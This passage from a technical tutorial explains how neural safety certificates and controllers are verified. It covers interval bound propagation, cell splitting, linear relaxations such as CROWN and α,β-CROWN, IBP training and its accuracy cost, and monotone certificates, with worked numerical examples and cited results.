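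Training can bring a network close to an exact tie, because a loss that drops to zero as soon as V reaches the threshold does not push V any higher. A common remedy is to train for a stricter condition than the verifier will check. In *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025) multiply the training target for the unsafe set by a constant κ > 1. For a required probability of 0.9 and κ = 1.2, the target is 12, while the verifier requires only 10.

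### How many cells a proof takes

Suppose that the gap in a cell of side w is at most g·w for some number g, and that the margin is at least δ in every cell. A cell passes if its gap is no larger than its margin, so it is enough that

g·w ≤ δ, or w ≤ δ/g.

A region of volume 1 in n dimensions contains (1/w)^n cells of side w. The largest cells guaranteed to pass have side δ/g, so a uniform grid of them has about (g/δ)^n cells. For the example network, g is 1. For any ReLU network, g can be set to half the product of the layers' norms, because the gap is at most that product times the cell's radius, but this value is usually larger than necessary.

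With g = 10, the numbers are:

| Margin | Cells per axis | Cells for n = 2 | Cells for n = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10,000 | 10^12 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 40,000 | 6.4 × 10^13 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 10^18 |

Halving the margin multiplies the number of cells by 4 in two dimensions and by 64 in six. For a network with six inputs and two hidden layers of 128 ReLUs, one IBP pass takes 34,560 multiplications. At ten trillion multiplications per second, the 10^12 cells in the first row take about an hour. The 10^18 cells in the last row take about 110 years, whereas the million cells for n = 2 take a few milliseconds. The bounds are only part of the computation for a RASM, because the decrease test needs many more passes at each grid point.

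Splitting only flagged cells can greatly reduce these numbers. A cell of side w is flagged only if its margin is below g·w, so small cells occur only where V comes close to the threshold. On the unit square with a threshold of 1 − 1/1,024, a uniform grid needs 1,048,576 cells. Local splitting proves the property with 4,093 bounds, because V is close to the threshold only along one edge. Halving the margin here roughly doubles the number of bounds, whereas it would quadruple the number of cells in a uniform grid.

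The saving is even greater if V has a single lowest point and rises away from it at a rate s. The flagged cells of side w then all lie within about (g/s)·w of that point, so their number stays roughly the same from round to round. Halving the margin adds one round, but the number of cells per round still depends heavily on the dimension. If g/s is 10, the flagged cells can fill a block about 20 cells wide in each direction, or 400 cells in two dimensions and 64 million in six.

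### Refining the whole grid or only some cells

Žikelić and colleagues refine the whole grid each time they retrain the networks, rather than splitting flagged cells within a round. This is simple, and the new network needs new bounds everywhere anyway, but the method uses small cells in regions where large ones would do. In their experiment on repairing poorly trained controllers, the successful runs finished after 3 or 4 rounds of training and checking, while the runs that reached the three-hour limit had completed between 7 and 10.

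As long as the verifier in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* finds no hard violation, it splits the cells that failed and rechecks only the new parts. Once it finds a hard violation, it stops splitting, because the certificate has to change anyway, and returns all the failed points to training, including those that may be false alarms.

This verifier checks for hard violations only at the centres of the cells, which are the grid points. It may therefore split a cell several times before it finds a violation at a corner, as happened with the threshold of 1.1. This adds little work if the initial grid is fine, because V differs little between the centre of a small cell and its corners. On a coarse grid, evaluating V at a few more points in each flagged cell could avoid many splits.

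### How far to refine

Halving a cell may be too little or more than necessary. For failures of the expected-decrease condition, the same paper estimates a suitable mesh for each point. Let E be the left side of the logarithmic decrease test at a grid point x̃. The test is then

E < V_LB(x̃) − τK.

Here V_LB is the cell's lower bound, τ its mesh and τK the allowance. Solving for τ gives τ < (V_LB − E)/K. This estimate is cautious, because V_LB will rise when the cell shrinks. A second estimate replaces V_LB by the value V(x̃) at the centre, which V_LB can approach but not exceed, and multiplies the result by 0.8 because nearby points may need a finer mesh. The verifier takes the larger estimate:

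λ = max{0.8·(V(x̃) − E)/K, (V_LB(x̃) − E)/K}.

The new mesh is the larger of λ and C·τ, where C is a fixed factor below 1 that limits how much the mesh can shrink in one step.

For example, two points could fail the test with K = 15, τ = 0.01 and C = 0.1. The allowance is 0.15, so a point fails whenever V_LB − E is at most 0.15.

| | V − E | V_LB − E | New mesh | New cells in two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
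| Narrow failure | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.0087 | 4 |
| Wide failure | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.0016 | 49 |
| Fixed factor | any | any | 0.001 | 100 |

The last column counts whole cells, so 0.01/0.0087 rounds up to 2 cells per axis and 0.01/0.0016 rounds up to 7. A fixed factor of 0.1 would produce 100 cells in both cases.

The formula can give a mesh that is no finer than the current one. At (0.4, 0.8) in the shrinking example, with ten disturbance cells and the plain average in place of the logarithmic one, V is 2.2, E is 1.66 and K is 2. With a mesh of 0.2, V_LB is 2.0, and the test fails because 1.66 is not below 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6. The formula then gives λ = 0.8·0.54/2 = 0.216, which is larger than 0.2. A program that uses this rule therefore needs to force the mesh to shrink at every step. The problem disappears when K is large compared with the rate at which V_LB falls as the cell grows.

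For failures of the initial and safety conditions, the verifier always uses the fixed factor C. An estimate based on Lipschitz constants would make the cells too small, since IBP usually gives tighter bounds. The paper describes this as a minor limitation because the hardest failures in practice are those of the decrease condition. The factor (v − c)/(v − b) could replace C here without requiring a Lipschitz constant, but it does not always save work. For the unit square and the threshold of 0.75, it splits the square directly into 16 cells of side 0.25, for a total of 17 bounds, while splitting step by step takes 13.

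### What a false alarm contributes to training

When a cell in the unsafe set fails, Žikelić and colleagues add its corners to the training data, except for any that lie outside the unsafe set. The loss for this set is

max{1/(1 − p) − V(x), 0},

taken at the point x where it is largest. If V reaches the threshold 1/(1 − p) at a corner, the difference is zero or negative, so the corner adds nothing to the loss. It has no effect on the gradient either, as long as V stays at or above the threshold there. For the unit square and a threshold of 0.75, the differences at the four corners are −0.25, −0.25, −1.25 and −2.25. The loss is 0 at all of them, and training has no reason to change the network.

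A false alarm of this kind therefore adds no loss for training to reduce, and only the finer grid in the next round can remove it. The same is true of a real violation inside a cell whose corners all meet the threshold. If the network computes |x − 0.3| and the threshold is 0.1, the two ends of the interval add no loss, although the output falls to 0 between them. In this example, returning the lowest point found by gradient descent would give training a loss to reduce.

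The decrease condition works differently because its loss includes the allowance. At a point x, the loss is

max{average of V after one step − V(x) + τK, 0}.

If V falls on average at a point, but by less than τK, the point satisfies the certificate's actual condition but still adds to the loss, so training favors a larger decrease. In the shrinking example, V falls from 2.2 to an average of 1.6, and the original test has K = 4. With a mesh of τ = 0.16, the allowance τK is 0.64 and the loss is 1.6 − 2.2 + 0.64 = 0.04.

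This does not cover every false alarm in the decrease test. The loss estimates the average from samples, while the verifier uses an upper bound. With a mesh of 0.12 and four disturbance cells, the test requires a bound below 2.2 − 0.48 = 1.72, but the verifier computes 1.75, so the test fails. With the true average of 1.6, the expression in the loss is 1.6 − 2.2 + 0.48 = −0.12, so the loss is 0. The solution is to use more disturbance cells rather than train more on the point.

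*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* adds a small positive number ε to the initial and safety losses. The loss for the unsafe set then becomes zero only when V exceeds the threshold by at least ε. With ε = 0.3 and a threshold of 0.75, a corner where V is 1 contributes 0.05 before scaling. Points just above the threshold still affect training, which builds a margin that makes loose bounds less likely to cause false alarms. The program stores the failed points in fixed-size lists and replaces a fixed fraction of the entries at random each round, so false alarms cannot make the lists grow without limit.

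### Limits on splitting

A verifier needs a stopping rule because it would otherwise keep splitting zero-margin cells forever. Neustroev and colleagues set a maximum depth. Their certificates are for continuous-time systems with random noise, and the decrease condition requires the expected rate of change of V to be negative. The program computes an upper bound on this rate for each cell. If the bound is not negative, the program halves the cell in every dimension and tries again, up to the maximum depth. Neustroev and colleagues often found bounds that were not negative, because the rate involves quadratic terms and its bounds are much looser than those on V itself.

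A depth limit guarantees that the check ends, but the check can still take a long time. With a depth of 5, one cell can turn into 1,024 in two dimensions and into about a billion in six. The published experiments have two state variables. For a pendulum, a check took 14.9 seconds on average and a run needed an average of 3.2 checks. For a system from financial mathematics, the averages were 21.1 seconds and 11.2 checks.

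The program splits cells only for the decrease condition. For the initial and unsafe sets, it uses the bounds to compute a guaranteed probability of 1 − α/β, where α is the highest upper bound on any initial cell and β is the lowest lower bound on any unsafe cell. If the result is too low, training continues without any splitting, even if loose bounds are the only reason. For the example network and the same initial and unsafe sets as before, the exact values of α and β give 40%, cells of side 0.25 give 22% and cells of side 0.05 give 37%. If the user requires 30%, the certificate is good enough, but with cells of side 0.25 the program would go back to training instead of using smaller cells.

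Training does not use the failed cells either. Each batch is made up of points sampled from the state space, so a failed check affects the network only by making it train longer.

If training ends without a successful check, the algorithm of Neustroev and colleagues returns "No". It does not search the failed cells for real violations, so "No" means only that it found no proof. The algorithm of Žikelić and colleagues returns "Unknown" in the same situation, which is more accurate. A more informative verifier would list each undecided cell with its lower bound and lowest tested value. The user could then see whether the remaining cells have almost no margin or the verifier just needs more time.

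### Using a failed proof to choose the next split

A failed proof contains information about where the bound is loose, which Li, Song and Li (2026) use to choose the next split in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*. Their verifier bounds the network from below by a linear function of the inputs and checks whether this function stays above the threshold. If it doesn't, the function's lowest point in the box is a candidate counterexample. This point is the corner where each input takes its lower end if its coefficient is positive or zero and its upper end if the coefficient is negative, so no search is needed. The verifier then evaluates the real network at this corner. If the value violates the property, the property is false. Otherwise, the counterexample is spurious, meaning it exists only because the bound is loose.

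Li and colleagues considered two other ways to find a candidate. Linear programming would give the exact lowest point of the relaxed network, but it usually runs on a CPU, so it would slow down a verifier that handles thousands of subproblems at once on a GPU. Gradient search is faster but may return only points that satisfy the property, which neither prove that it holds everywhere nor show where the bound fails.

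The verifier splits on an unstable ReLU instead of cutting the box. A ReLU is unstable if its input can be negative or positive within the box. In one subproblem the input is at least 0 and in the other it is negative, so the ReLU is linear in both. A simple rule is to choose the ReLU with the widest input interval, but Li and colleagues give an example where this is a poor choice.

Suppose one neuron has the input interval [−2, 18] and another has [−4, 4], and both have the same weight in the next layer. The verifier bounds each ReLU from above by the straight line between its values at the two ends of the interval. At the spurious counterexample, the first neuron's input is 8. The line gives 0.9·8 + 1.8 = 9 while the ReLU gives 8, an error of 1. The second neuron's input is 0, where the line gives 2 and the ReLU gives 0, an error of 2. The second neuron contributes twice as much to the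 failure despite its narrower interval, so the verifier should split it first. On networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues report smaller search trees and shorter running times with this approach than with established methods.

Splitting on neurons can also prove that V is at least 1 in the example network. The second ReLU is unstable on the unit square, and splitting on it leaves the two linear cases that gave the exact minimum. V is at least 1 in both, so a verifier that tracks linear functions needs only this one split. Plain IBP would gain nothing in the subproblem with x1 ≥ x2, because it would still combine a smallest sum of 0 with a largest difference of 1 and return a lower bound of 0.

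A network has finitely many ReLUs, so splitting on them eventually ends, even when the margin is zero. The number of subproblems can reach 2^k for k unstable ReLUs, whereas the computation needed to cut boxes depends on the number of inputs. Li and colleagues split neurons because their networks classify images and have hundreds or thousands of inputs. A certificate for a system with two state variables may have 256 ReLUs but only two inputs, so cutting boxes often takes less computation, as long as there is some margin.

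## Obtaining tighter bounds

Splitting the box into smaller cells shrinks the gap between the bound and the true minimum, but the number of cells grows quickly with the number of inputs. A user can also train the network so that IBP's bounds on it are nearly tight, or replace IBP with a method that tracks how each neuron's value depends on the inputs.

### Training on the bound

IBP training computes the loss from the bounds that IBP returns for a box around each input, rather than at the input alone. For a classifier, the training program computes an upper bound on the result of subtracting the right class's score from each wrong class's score, and minimises ln(1 + the sum of the exponentials of these bounds). Gradient descent can minimise this loss because each IBP bound is a function of the weights made up of sums, products, absolute values and ReLUs, so it has a gradient almost everywhere.

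The same idea works for a certificate V. If V must be at least c on a cell and its lower bound there is b, the loss max{c − b, 0} is positive whenever the cell is flagged. Žikelić and colleagues instead compute the loss from the values of V at the cell's corners, so a falsely flagged cell may add nothing to the loss.

To see what training on the bound does, let it adjust one weight w of the example network:

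V(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(w·x1 − x2) + 1.

The original network has w = 1. For w between 0 and 1, the second neuron's input lies in [−1, w] on the unit square, so IBP's lower bound is 0 − w + 1 = 1 − w. The true minimum is 1 for every w in this range. With a threshold of 0.75, the loss is 0.75 − (1 − w) = w − 0.25, and gradient descent reduces w to 0.25. One IBP pass then proves the property on the whole square.

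But training has changed the function. Its value at (1, 0), which is 2 − w, has risen from 1 to 1.75. Suppose a second condition requires V to be at most 1.2 at that point. The original network meets both conditions. However, the second condition requires w ≥ 0.8, and IBP can prove the first on the whole square only if w ≤ 0.25, so no single w satisfies both requirements.

### What training does to tightness

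Mao and colleagues measure this effect using tightness, the exact radius divided by the IBP radius. In a ReLU network, they compute tightness at a single input by removing every ReLU that receives a negative value there and applying the formula for linear layers to the rest.

Where both ReLUs of the adjusted example network are active, a tiny box of radius ε has an exact output radius of (1 − w + 2)ε and an IBP output radius of (1 + w + 2)ε. Their ratio, the tightness, is (3 − w)/(3 + w), which rises from 0.5 to about 0.85 as training lowers w from 1 to 0.25.

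Mao and colleagues also prove a general result for linear networks. Let R(ε) be the average cross-entropy loss on the IBP bounds for boxes of radius ε. Then R(0) is the ordinary loss, and R(ε) − R(0) is the extra loss that the boxes cause. Under the theorem's conditions, the tightness τ satisfies

⟨∇(R(ε) − R(0)), ∇τ⟩ ≤ 0,

where both gradients are with respect to the weights. A small gradient-descent step of size η on the extra loss changes τ by about −η times this inner product, so it does not lower the tightness.

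The theorem's conditions are demanding. All pairs of inputs and outputs must have the same tightness, and a change in the weights must affect the exact radii much less than the IBP radii. If c is an upper bound on the ratio of the first effect to the second, and M is the largest row sum of absolute values in the merged weight matrix, the theorem applies when c is at most 1/(1 + 4M), which is about 0.024 for M = 10. The theorem also covers only the extra loss, so the gradient of the ordinary loss R(0) can still reduce the tightness.

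The experiments give stronger evidence that the effect occurs in practice. Mao and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for pixel changes between 0.00001 and 0.05. Under IBP training, tightness rose with box size, up to 0.98, while adversarial training barely changed tightness.

### The price in accuracy

Several training methods use IBP less heavily. IBP-R adds the IBP bounds to adversarial training as a weak penalty, and SABR applies IBP only to a small box around a damaging input that a search has found. COLT does not use IBP bounds at all. Mao and colleagues compared these methods on the same four-layer network for CIFAR-10, taking the accuracies of COLT and IBP-R from earlier publications:

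| Method | Pixel change | Tightness | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | – |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
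| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust. For the small pixel change, full IBP training lowers ordinary accuracy by 18 percentage points compared with adversarial training and also gives the lowest certified accuracy. For the larger change, the networks with tighter bounds have higher certified accuracy, though they still classify fewer images correctly.

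IBP-R can reach 62.0% with a tightness of only 0.033 because the verifier does not have to be IBP. Mao and colleagues certified their own networks with MN-BaB, which combines more precise bounds with splitting. A user who plans to verify with plain IBP needs a much tighter network and must give up more accuracy to get it.

SABR's setting λ is the size of its small box as a fraction of the full one. SABR is equivalent to IBP training at λ = 1 and to adversarial training at λ = 0. For a pixel change of 2/255, reducing λ from 1 improved both accuracies until the tightness fell below 0.5, at λ = 0.4. Tightness depended mainly on the size of the box propagated during training, rather than on the size of the change the network had to withstand.

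The network's depth and width also matter. When Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP, the share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at 7 layers. Widening the layers kept raising this share by smaller and smaller amounts, even though an untrained network's bounds become looser as it gets wider. On the test images, networks with two or four times the usual width had higher certified accuracy in every comparison but one, but the gains were small. For example, doubling the width with SABR on CIFAR-10 raised certified accuracy from 62.84% to 63.28%.

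### Penalising large layer norms

The gap is at most Lρ, where L is the product of the layers' norms and ρ is the cell's radius. Penalizing these norms during training therefore limits the gap. The GloRo training method adds λ·g(K) to the loss, where K is the product of the spectral norms, g is an increasing function and λ sets the strength of the penalty. It estimates each spectral norm by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the weight matrix and its transpose.

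*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) applies GloRo to a network that reconstructs images from a noisy radio signal. Training cut the largest decoder's K from 215.6 to 25.5. The certified limit on the average pixel error fell from above 1, which is useless for pixel values between 0 and 1, to 0.08.

A norm penalty does not necessarily improve the tightness, because shrinking all the weights by the same factor leaves it unchanged. The penalty also has a limited ability to flatten a certificate, which must still rise by a required amount between its initial and unsafe sets.

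### Keeping linear functions of the inputs

The other remedy is to bound each neuron with linear functions of the inputs instead of two numbers, without changing the network. Terms from different paths can then cancel before the verifier computes a numerical bound.

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, by Wang, Pei and colleagues, presents ReluVal, a verifier that keeps neurons as formulas in the inputs where it can. Its example network has an input x in [4, 6], an input y in [1, 5] and two hidden ReLUs with inputs 2x + 3y and x + y. The output is the first ReLU minus the second, and the property requires it to be at most 20. Plain interval bound propagation (IBP) bounds the hidden neurons by [11, 27] and [5, 11], which gives [0, 22] for the output. Since both neurons are always positive, ReluVal can subtract their formulas to get x + 2y, which lies in [6,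 16], so one pass proves the property. IBP can also prove it, but only after splitting the range of y in half, which gives output bounds of [2, 16] for the lower half and [6, 20] for the upper.

When a ReLU is unstable, ReluVal discards the formula and continues with constants. On the unit square, the example network's second ReLU is unstable, so ReluVal replaces its output with the interval [0, 1]. The lower bound becomes x1 + x2 − 1 + 1 = x1 + x2, whose minimum of 0 is no better than the bound from IBP.

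Wang and colleagues report that symbolic intervals removed 85.67% of the overestimation of plain interval arithmetic in their tests. Symbolic intervals and repeated splitting together made ReluVal about 200 times faster on average than Reluplex. On an eight-core machine, ReluVal proved one property within four hours that Reluplex had not settled in five days.

### The line above an unstable ReLU

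Later methods, such as DeepPoly and CROWN, keep a linear function even when a ReLU is unstable. They enclose the ReLU between two straight lines.

Let the ReLU's input z lie in [l, u], with l < 0 < u. A line that stays above the ReLU on this interval must be at least 0 at z = l and at least u at z = u. The lowest such line passes through (l, 0) and (u, u), which gives

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

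The inequality also holds between the ends, because ReLU is convex and a convex graph never rises above the straight line joining two of its points. The error is largest at z = 0, where the line equals −ul/(u − l) and the ReLU is 0. Any αz with α between 0 and 1 works as the lower line, because it is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

To bound the output from below, the verifier starts at the last layer and works backwards. It replaces each ReLU with its lower line if the ReLU's coefficient is positive and with its upper line if it is negative. It then substitutes the affine function of the previous layer for each ReLU's input, adds up the coefficients, and repeats these steps until only the network's inputs remain. The affine rule from IBP then gives the minimum of the resulting linear function over the cell.

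On the unit square, the example network's first ReLU is simply x1 + x2. The second has an input in [−1, 1], so its upper line is 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.5. Therefore

V ≥ (x1 + x2) − 0.5(x1 − x2) − 0.5 + 1 = 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 0.5.

The minimum of this function is 0.5, at (0, 0), which lies between the IBP bound of 0 and the true minimum of 1. The remaining gap of 0.5 is the error of the upper line at z = 0.

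With a threshold of 0.75, the verifier still has to split the square, but one split into four is now enough:

| Cell | Lower function | Linear bound | IBP bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.5] × [0, 0.5] | 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| [0.5, 1] × [0, 0.5] | 2·x2 + 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| [0, 0.5] × [0.5, 1] | x1 + x2 + 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| [0.5, 1] × [0.5, 1] | 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.5 |

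The proof takes 5 bounds, compared with 13 for IBP. Only cells that the diagonal x1 = x2 cuts through contain an unstable ReLU, so the linear bound is exact everywhere else. On a ten-by-ten grid, it is 0.05 too low on 10 cells, while IBP is 0.1 too low on 55. The advantage grows as the margin shrinks. For a threshold of 1 − 1/1,024, only the cell at the corner (0, 0) fails in each round, so the proof takes 37 bounds, compared with 4,093 for IBP.

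Linear functions can also preserve connections between the inputs. In the radio example, an error in the receiver's estimate of the channel rotates all the incoming symbols by the same unknown angle. Giving each symbol its own interval treats these rotations as independent. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* instead adds a linear layer that computes every symbol from the two coordinates of the shared rotation. For the largest decoder, this lowered the median error bound from 0.46 to 0.27. With angles of up to 10 degrees, the verifier certified 192 cases instead of 19. The extra layer would not help IBP, which would immediately turn the two coordinates back into separate intervals for the symbols.

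### Choosing the lower slope

The bounds l and u determine the upper line, but the verifier can choose the slope α of the lower line. DeepPoly sets α to 0 or 1, whichever gives the smaller area between the two lines. That area is u(u − l)/2 for α = 0 and −l(u − l)/2 for α = 1, so DeepPoly uses 1 when u is larger than −l.

This rule ignores the rest of the network. For example,

ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(x + 1) + 0.5

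equals |x|/2 on [−1, 1] and has minimum 0. The second ReLU's input is never negative, so the linear lower function is αx − 0.5(x + 1) + 0.5 = (α − 0.5)x. Its minimum is −|α − 0.5|. Slopes of 0 and 1 both give −0.5, the same as IBP, but a slope of 0.5 gives the exact value.

The α-CROWN method finds such slopes by gradient ascent on the bound. In this example, starting from α = 0, the bound rises by 1 per unit of α, so five steps of 0.1 reach the best slope. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any time, but each step requires another backward pass through the network.

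With a badly chosen slope, the linear bound can fall below IBP's. If the output is a single ReLU with an input in [−1, 2], DeepPoly's rule chooses α = 1 and gives a lower bound of −1, while IBP gives 0. A verifier can avoid this by computing both bounds and keeping the higher one.

### Branch and bound in α,β-CROWN

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines optimised linear bounds with splitting. It repeatedly searches for violations, computes bounds and splits, as in the procedure for flagged cells. It can handle tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how to use it for control problems.

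The linear lower function also helps to choose which input to cut. If ai is the coefficient of input i, the verifier cuts the input with the largest |ai|·(ui − li), because it changes the linear function most over the box. For the example network on the unit square, the coefficients are 0.5 and 1.5, so the verifier cuts x2. With a threshold of 0.75, the lower half's bound of 2/3 is too low, so the verifier cuts that half again in x2. The two parts have bounds of 0.8 and 1.1, which completes the proof after five bounds. These cuts would not help IBP, but the linear bound for a strip of height h along the bottom edge is 1/(1 + h), which approaches the true minimum as h shrinks.

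The verifier can also split on an unstable ReLU. In the network ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1) on the unit square, consider the case x1 ≥ x2, where the output is 2·x1 − x2. Its minimum over the whole square is −1, at (0, 1), but that point violates x1 ≥ x2. The verifier therefore subtracts a multiple β ≥ 0 of x1 − x2 from the output. This cannot raise the value where x1 ≥ x2, so the minimum over the square is still a valid lower bound for this case. With β = 1 the function becomes x1, whose minimum of 0 is exact for this case. The verifier optimises β together with the slopes (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026, *Closing the Loop*).

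### Bounding a whole condition at once

Linear bounds can cover an entire certificate condition, including the controller and the system's dynamics. α,β-CROWN represents the condition as a graph of simple operations and encloses each operation between linear functions. For a product of x in [lx, ux] and y in [ly, uy], one lower function follows from (x − lx)(y − ly) ≥ 0:

xy ≥ ly·x + lx·y − lx·ly.

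The tutorial also covers sine, division and other operations common in models of physical systems. For continuous-time systems, the verifier can add the gradient of V to the graph and bound it the same way.

Treating the condition as one expression lets V at the current state and V at the next state partly cancel. Suppose each step halves both coordinates of the state, so the decrease is V(x) − V(x/2). On the cell [0.6, 0.8] × [0.2, 0.4], both ReLUs are active, so V(x) is 2·x2 + 1 and V(x/2) is x2 + 1. The decrease is therefore x2, which is at least 0.2. IBP bounds the two values separately, giving at least 1.2 for V(x) and at most 1.5 for V(x/2). Its lower bound on the decrease is −0.3, so it cannot prove that V falls. The linear bound proves the decrease at every state in the cell without the Lipschitz allowance τK of the grid test.

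The conditions often apply only where V is below some level ρ, so Li and colleagues check that at every state in the box, either V decreases and the next state stays in the box, or V is at least ρ. A part of the box passes if the bounds prove that the same alternative holds at every state in it. Near a stable equilibrium, V and its decrease both approach zero, so the margin vanishes and splitting may never finish. The tutorial therefore allows a small tolerance or, in continuous time, excludes a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

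These conditions suit systems without randomness or with disturbances of limited size. A reach-avoid supermartingale requires V to decrease on average, so its verifier would still have to divide the disturbances into cells and add up the bounds, weighted by each cell's probability.

### Bounding several neurons together

Even the best linear bounds on individual ReLUs leave a gap that constraints relating several ReLUs can sometimes remove. In the example network on the unit square, the second ReLU's output never exceeds the first's. Adding this inequality gives the bound V ≥ 1, which matches the exact minimum.

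Computing joint constraints for every neuron is slow. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them only for a few neurons. They choose these neurons with rules that verifiers normally use to decide where to split, since those rules already pick out neurons whose individual bounds are too loose. They added the method to the verifier Marabou and tested it on robustness questions for MNIST classifiers. The modified verifier solved 49% more of these questions than the standard version, in 17% less time.

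### Results on controllers

Akinwande and colleagues apply branch and bound to a neural controller that acts on a system over many time steps. Their program, CLIPPER, bounds the system's dynamics above and below by linear functions and combines these bounds with the controller's network in one graph covering all the steps. It can split the set of starting states, a neuron in the controller, or the range of a state at an intermediate step.

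They tested CLIPPER on the 12 control benchmarks of ARCH-COMP 2025, a competition for verifying systems with neural controllers. All programs worked with a version of each benchmark in discrete time steps. CLIPPER produced results on 10 of the 12. It certified six of the eight properties that hold, and it computed the reachable states for the four benchmarks whose properties do not hold. CORA, which encloses states in slanted shapes and the second most successful program, solved eight. The times in seconds include some of CLIPPER's weaker results:

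| Benchmark | State variables | Time steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | failed | 20.0 | unsupported |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | 14.6 | failed | 61.1 | unsupported |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | failed | 3,941 |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 | failed | unsupported |
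| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | failed | failed | failed | unsupported |

The airplane property is false, so the times in that row are for computing the reachable states. OvertPoly turns the problem into an optimisation with binary variables, which explains its long running time on the unicycle. immrax bounds the controller and the dynamics separately.

CLIPPER is slower than CORA on the unicycle and navigation tasks. Akinwande and colleagues suspect that the wrapping effect is the cause. CLIPPER encloses the reachable states at each step in an axis-aligned box, but these systems rotate the set as the vehicle turns, so the box fits loosely. CLIPPER compensates with more splits, which take time.

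### Certificates with exact corners

If V never decreases when an input increases, evaluating it once at a cell's lower corner gives its exact minimum over the cell. A verifier can sometimes prove that V has this property within a cell. ReluVal uses interval arithmetic to bound the gradient of the output and looks for inputs whose partial derivatives have a constant sign. On the unit square, the example network's first ReLU has slope 1 and its second has a slope between 0 and 1, so the derivative of V with respect to x1 lies in [0, 1] and the derivative with respect to x2 lies in [1, 2]. Neither derivative is negative, so the minimum is V(0, 0) = 1. This proves the property being verified even for a threshold of 1, which IBP cannot do with any number of splits.

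In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) build certificates that are monotone everywhere. They assume that the system is also monotone, so a larger state or input never leads to a smaller next state, and that every state above an unsafe state is unsafe. Road traffic is an example, since more cars now never lead to fewer later, and congestion occurs above a critical density. Under these assumptions, they prove that a safe system always has a monotone certificate.

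In the simplest form of the method, the verifier checks three conditions for a certificate B with levels γ ≤ δ < η:

- B is at most γ at the upper corner of every cell that covers initial states.
- B is at least η at the lower corner of every cell that covers unsafe states.
- If B is at most δ at a cell's lower corner, B is at most δ at the state that follows the cell's upper corner.

The last condition covers every state x in the cell. If B(x) is at most δ, so is B at the lower corner. The state that follows x is no larger than the one that follows the upper corner, so B is also at most δ at the state that follows x. This check can still raise false alarms because it combines two different corners. When it does, the program refines the cells.

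ReLU networks with nonnegative weights are monotone, but they can represent only convex functions. Alavi and colleagues therefore take the smallest output of several such networks. Each network's input is the maximum of some increasing linear functions of the state. They prove that this design can approximate any monotone function with bounded derivatives.

The largest system tested was a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables. Training and certification took 787 seconds and 13,666 calls to a simulator. For a traffic network with 1,000 state variables, they took 542 seconds and 151,001 calls. In both cases, one comparison method did not converge within 12 hours and another ran out of memory. A uniform grid would be impossible for the oscillator network, since even two divisions per axis would produce 2^13,659 cells. But the result depends on the structure of the system, and monotone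 certificates do not suit tasks such as the pendulum, whose target lies in the middle of the region.

### Many cheap cells or fewer expensive ones

A tighter bound is worth using only if it shortens the whole proof. Suppose the bound takes k times as long to compute per cell as IBP and has a gap q times smaller. With n inputs, a uniform grid then needs about q^n times fewer cells, so the proof is faster if q^n > k.

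For a certificate with two inputs and two hidden layers of 128 ReLUs, an IBP pass takes 33,536 multiplications. A linear bound that applies backward substitution to every neuron takes about 83,000 in its matrix products, so k is about 2.5. The linear bound makes up for the extra computation if it reduces the gap by a factor of 1.6.

Adding a third hidden layer of the same size raises the total to about 4.4 million multiplications, 66 times as many as for IBP, because each neuron in that layer needs its own backward pass through a large matrix. With two inputs, the gap would have to shrink by a factor of about 8 to offset the extra computation. A factor of about 2 is enough with six inputs, because halving the gap then cuts the number of cells by a factor of 64.

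To reduce computation, the verifier can take the intervals for the hidden neurons from IBP and use backward substitution only for the output. This takes about 1.5 times as much computation as plain IBP, whatever the number of layers, but the wider hidden intervals make the lines looser. All these figures exclude the time for moving data and any optimisation of the slopes, which multiplies the computation by the number of optimisation steps.

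Akinwande and colleagues measured a similar trade-off between two kinds of linear bounds on the dynamics of the unicycle. The more precise kind reduced the volume of the computed set by a factor of about 3.3, but took 88 seconds instead of 12.4. They chose the faster kind and relied on splitting to recover the precision. The experiment did not include IBP on the network and covered only one benchmark.

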